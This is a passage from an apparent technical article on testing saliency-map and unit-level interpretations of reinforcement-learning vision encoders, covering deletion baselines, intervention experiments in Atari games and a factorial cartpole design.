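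A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can decide which method scores better. For example, suppose a unit computes $z = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the image has $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. IG from a black baseline attributes 0.9 to $x_1$ and 0.6 to $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first, whereas the gradient ranks $x_2$ first because its values are 1 and 2. The table shows the deletion score of each order, which is the sum of the unit's outputs after one and two replacements.

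| Order | Black fill-in | Fill-in that darkens each pixel by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first (IG) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 1.3 + 0.9 = 2.2 |
| $x_2$ first (gradient) | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 |

IG scores better with the black fill-in, and the gradient scores better with the other fill-in. For any weighted sum, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so the best deletion order ranks pixels by this quantity, which is their IG attribution with the fill-in as the baseline. A deletion test therefore favours IG computed with the test's fill-in as its baseline, whether that is black or a blurred copy of the image.

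In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same instability in practice. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 photograph classifier, using over 2,000 images and fill-ins that included single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. Changing the fill-in substantially changed how the methods ranked on the deletion test.

They also prove that a zero fill-in favours IG and gradient times input on linear models, and conclude that added uniform noise favours the plain gradient. The second proof has a sign problem. Their noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, so changing the pixels with the largest weights first raises the output fastest, which is the worst order for deletion. The conclusion holds if the noise darkens the pixels instead. With either sign, the best order depends on the fill-in.

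Insertion gave a much steadier ranking, but this is because its score mostly rewards maps that quickly bring the image back to something familiar to the classifier. The test starts with an image made entirely of fill-in, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from the training data. Their tests also show a trade-off among the usual fill-ins, since those that remove more information produce stranger images.

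One compromise is to search for an image that sets the classifier's last hidden layer to zero. This does not work for an encoder whose units end in tanh, because zero is an ordinary value for such a unit. Deletion scores for these units should also measure how far the output moves from its original value in either direction, rather than how far it drops, because a unit's sign is arbitrary.

Even with an ideal fill-in, deleting the pole can only show that its pixels matter. It can't show which property the unit responds to, because deletion removes the pole's length, colour, angle and position together.

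### Changing the state of a game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps. Of 90 reinforcement learning papers, 11 used these maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three came with further experimental evidence.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to illustrate the strategies of Atari agents, and shows them alongside versions of the games that hide elements such as the score or a minimap. The agent for the altered games is newly trained, so a difference between the original and altered maps reflects a change in policy as well as in input.

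Atrey and colleagues tested claims on a single agent using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set object positions and other parts of the game state. They first restated each claim so that an experiment could refute it, specifying which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score well by opening a tunnel through it. Maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If it has, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlighting faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and the map did not flip when the scene was mirrored. These results are evidence against the agent having learned a general rule about tunnels,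 though it might still recognise them in some places.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or counting down from 3,000, and averaged 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps each. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and brightness was between 0.041 and 0.274. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it did not indicate which alterations would reduce the reward.

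The third test examined whether enemies look brighter when they are close to the player, as they had seemed to. In recorded frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was −0.275 for one enemy, which fits that impression, but 0.119 for another. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. Analysing only recordings of the first enemy would therefore have supported an effect that the experiment did not reproduce.

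These maps came from three other saliency methods, and the agents all used the same learning algorithm, so the numbers are weak evidence about IG. The procedure still transfers well to IG, and it is simpler for an encoder because a researcher can record the unit's value after the change instead of judging whether the map moved as expected.

### Four renderings of the cartpole

The coloured cartpole suits such a test because it has two pole lengths and two colours. Dunion and colleagues already ran their agents separately on all four combinations. The agent trained with SVEA alone earned less on the two that were rare in training. Recording units on matched frames would show which of them carry length and which carry colour:

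1. Choose a simulator state, with a cart position, a pole angle and their velocities.
2. Render it with a long blue, a long green, a short blue and a short green pole. For a frame stack, use the same positions in all four versions of each frame, even though a longer pole would really swing differently.
3. Run the encoder on the four inputs and record every unit.
4. Calculate the effects of length, colour and their interaction for each unit.

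Write $z_{LB}$ for a unit's value with the long blue pole, and likewise for the others. The three effects are

$$E_{\text{length}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(z_{LB} - z_{SB}) + (z_{LG} - z_{SG})\bigr],$$

$$E_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(z_{LB} - z_{LG}) + (z_{SB} - z_{SG})\bigr],$$

$$E_{\text{inter}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(z_{LB} - z_{SB}) - (z_{LG} - z_{SG})\bigr].$$

The main effect of length is the average change from a short pole to a long one, and the main effect of color is the average change from green to blue. The interaction is half the difference between the effect of length for a blue pole and the effect of length for a green pole.

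The following numbers are illustrative. An upright pole stands against a black background. The long pole covers 20 pixels and the short one covers the lower 12. A blue pole has a blue value of 0.8 and a green value of 0 at each pixel, and a green pole has the reverse. Two units, without tanh, add up the blue values $b_i$ and green values $g_i$ over the 20 positions:

$$z_1 = 0.05\sum_i (b_i + g_i), \qquad z_2 = 0.05\sum_i (b_i - g_i).$$

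For both units, IG with a black baseline assigns 0.04 to the blue channel of each pole pixel in the frame with the long blue pole, and zero to everything else. Their maps are therefore identical, and a researcher might label both units "pole length".

| | Long blue | Long green | Short blue | Short green | Length | Colour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
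| $z_2$ | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The intervention supports the label for $z_1$ but contradicts it for $z_2$, which responds mainly to colour. More maps might not reveal this difference. If the researcher plots absolute values, as Dunion and colleagues do, the two units have the same map on all four frames. Signed maps would distinguish them, because the attributions of $z_2$ become negative when the pole is green.

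Testing length with only blue poles would also have failed, since both units change by 0.32 when a blue pole gets longer. In the green pair, lengthening the pole lowers $z_2$ by the same amount, so the average effect of length on $z_2$ is zero. That average is misleading by itself, and the interaction has to be reported next to it.

The three effects can be compared by their shares of the variance of the four values, which equals $(E_{\text{length}}^2 + E_{\text{colour}}^2 + E_{\text{inter}}^2)/4$. In $z_2$, colour accounts for 94% of this variance and the interaction for 6%.

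A unit can also respond only to the interaction between length and colour. If long poles are usually blue in training, a unit that detects the usual pairing might have values of 0.6 for the two common combinations and −0.2 for the two rare ones. Neither length nor colour would have an average effect, but their interaction would be 0.8. A map would again highlight the pole.

Changing the pole's length also changes the number of coloured pixels in the frame. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for interventions that alter more than the researcher intended. Adding a rendering of a short, thick pole with as many pixels as the long one would help distinguish a unit that responds to length from one that responds to coloured area.

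### Repeating the test

Testing the unit in one simulator state is not enough. The first unit above adds up pixels in a vertical column, so its response to length depends on the pole standing upright. If the pole tilts until only its lowest four pixels remain in the column, the unit outputs 0.16 for both lengths.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from physics puzzles, using a simulator that can save its state and resume from it under altered conditions. In one version of a catapult puzzle, removing a deflector made the solution fail, but shrinking the ball the player places did not. In another version, which needed a different strategy, the results were reversed.

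For the cartpole, a researcher could draw 100 states from recorded episodes and render each four times. The resulting 400 encoder runs give the effects for every unit and take less computation than IG maps of all the units for a single frame. The encoder is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of states.

The average effect over these states can hide a strong response. If lengthening the pole changes a unit by 0.4 in half the states and by −0.4 in the rest, the average is zero, so the root mean square should be reported too. Both should be compared with how much the unit varies across states when the pole's length is fixed. If a unit changes by 1 as the pole swings and by 0.1 when the pole gets longer, calling it a length unit would be misleading, even if no other unit responds more to length.

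With 56 units and three effects, the researcher has 168 averages to compare, and the largest will rank first partly because of the particular states used. Picking units on half of the states and measuring their effects on the other half avoids this bias.

Individual units cannot be compared across training runs, because unit 17 in one run has no counterpart in another. One can instead count the units in each run whose length effect is at least three times their colour effect, and compare the counts for the two training methods. One should also count these units in untrained encoders, for the same reason that maps are given randomisation tests. Units with random weights also respond when a pole gets longer, so a few may look specialised by chance.

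### From the unit to the action

A unit that responds to length may have no influence on the policy. To test this, one can take the encoder's output for the long pole, replace that unit's value with its value for the short pole, and run the policy head on the result. If the action does not change in any of the sampled states, the policy probably relies little on that unit alone for information about length.

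Work on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, shows why this step matters. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes, simple models that predict a property of the game from the network's internal values. It then used each probe to change those values and checked whether the agent's actions changed accordingly. Only the probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong causal effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar method to make an agent form and carry out plans worse than those it would otherwise have made, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the representation.

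Such edits can also mislead. In the 2024 work, changing the information about one square left contradictory information about others, and the researchers suspect that this made the network malfunction. Swapping one unit in the cartpole encoder leaves 55 others that may still encode a long pole. The action might then stay the same because other units also encode the length, or change because the edited combination of unit values never normally occurs. Swapping all the units that clearly respond to length together reduces the first problem, and comparing the edited vector with recorded ones can help detect the second.

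### When no simulator exists

On a real robot, nobody can replace the pole without changing anything else. An experimenter can still fit a different pole, return the cart to the same place and photograph it several times. A change in the unit's activation between poles is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between repeated photographs of the same pole.

Another option is to edit the image. Atrey and colleagues note that pixel edits could have reproduced their changes to the Breakout bricks. Repainting a pole is fairly easy, but lengthening it means drawing a new shadow and covering part of the background. A useful control is to edit the image without changing the property, for instance by cutting out the pole and pasting it back. If this changes the unit's activation, the editing itself is part of the measured effect.

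Dunion and Albrecht record the same moment with cameras at several viewpoints, so the scene stays fixed while its appearance changes. If a unit's value differs between the views, it depends on something other than the robot's state. Comparing views cannot show whether a unit responds to length or colour, because both are the same in every view.

As a last resort, a researcher can use recorded frames, either looking for pairs with nearly the same cart position and pole angle but different poles, or regressing the unit's activation on all the known properties. This is inefficient because pole length and colour are correlated in the training data. If they match in 95% of episodes, 1,000 episodes contain only about 25 of each rare combination. Estimating the effect of length separately from colour then takes about 5.3 times as many episodes as it would with equally common combinations. Additional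 frames from the same episode help less than they seem to, because the pole does not change within an episode.

Recording a unit's values is still an easy way to refute a claim about what it responds to. If a unit is thought to respond to pole length, but its values have the same distribution for long and short poles across many comparable states, the label is probably wrong. If the distributions differ, colour or another property correlated with length may be the cause.
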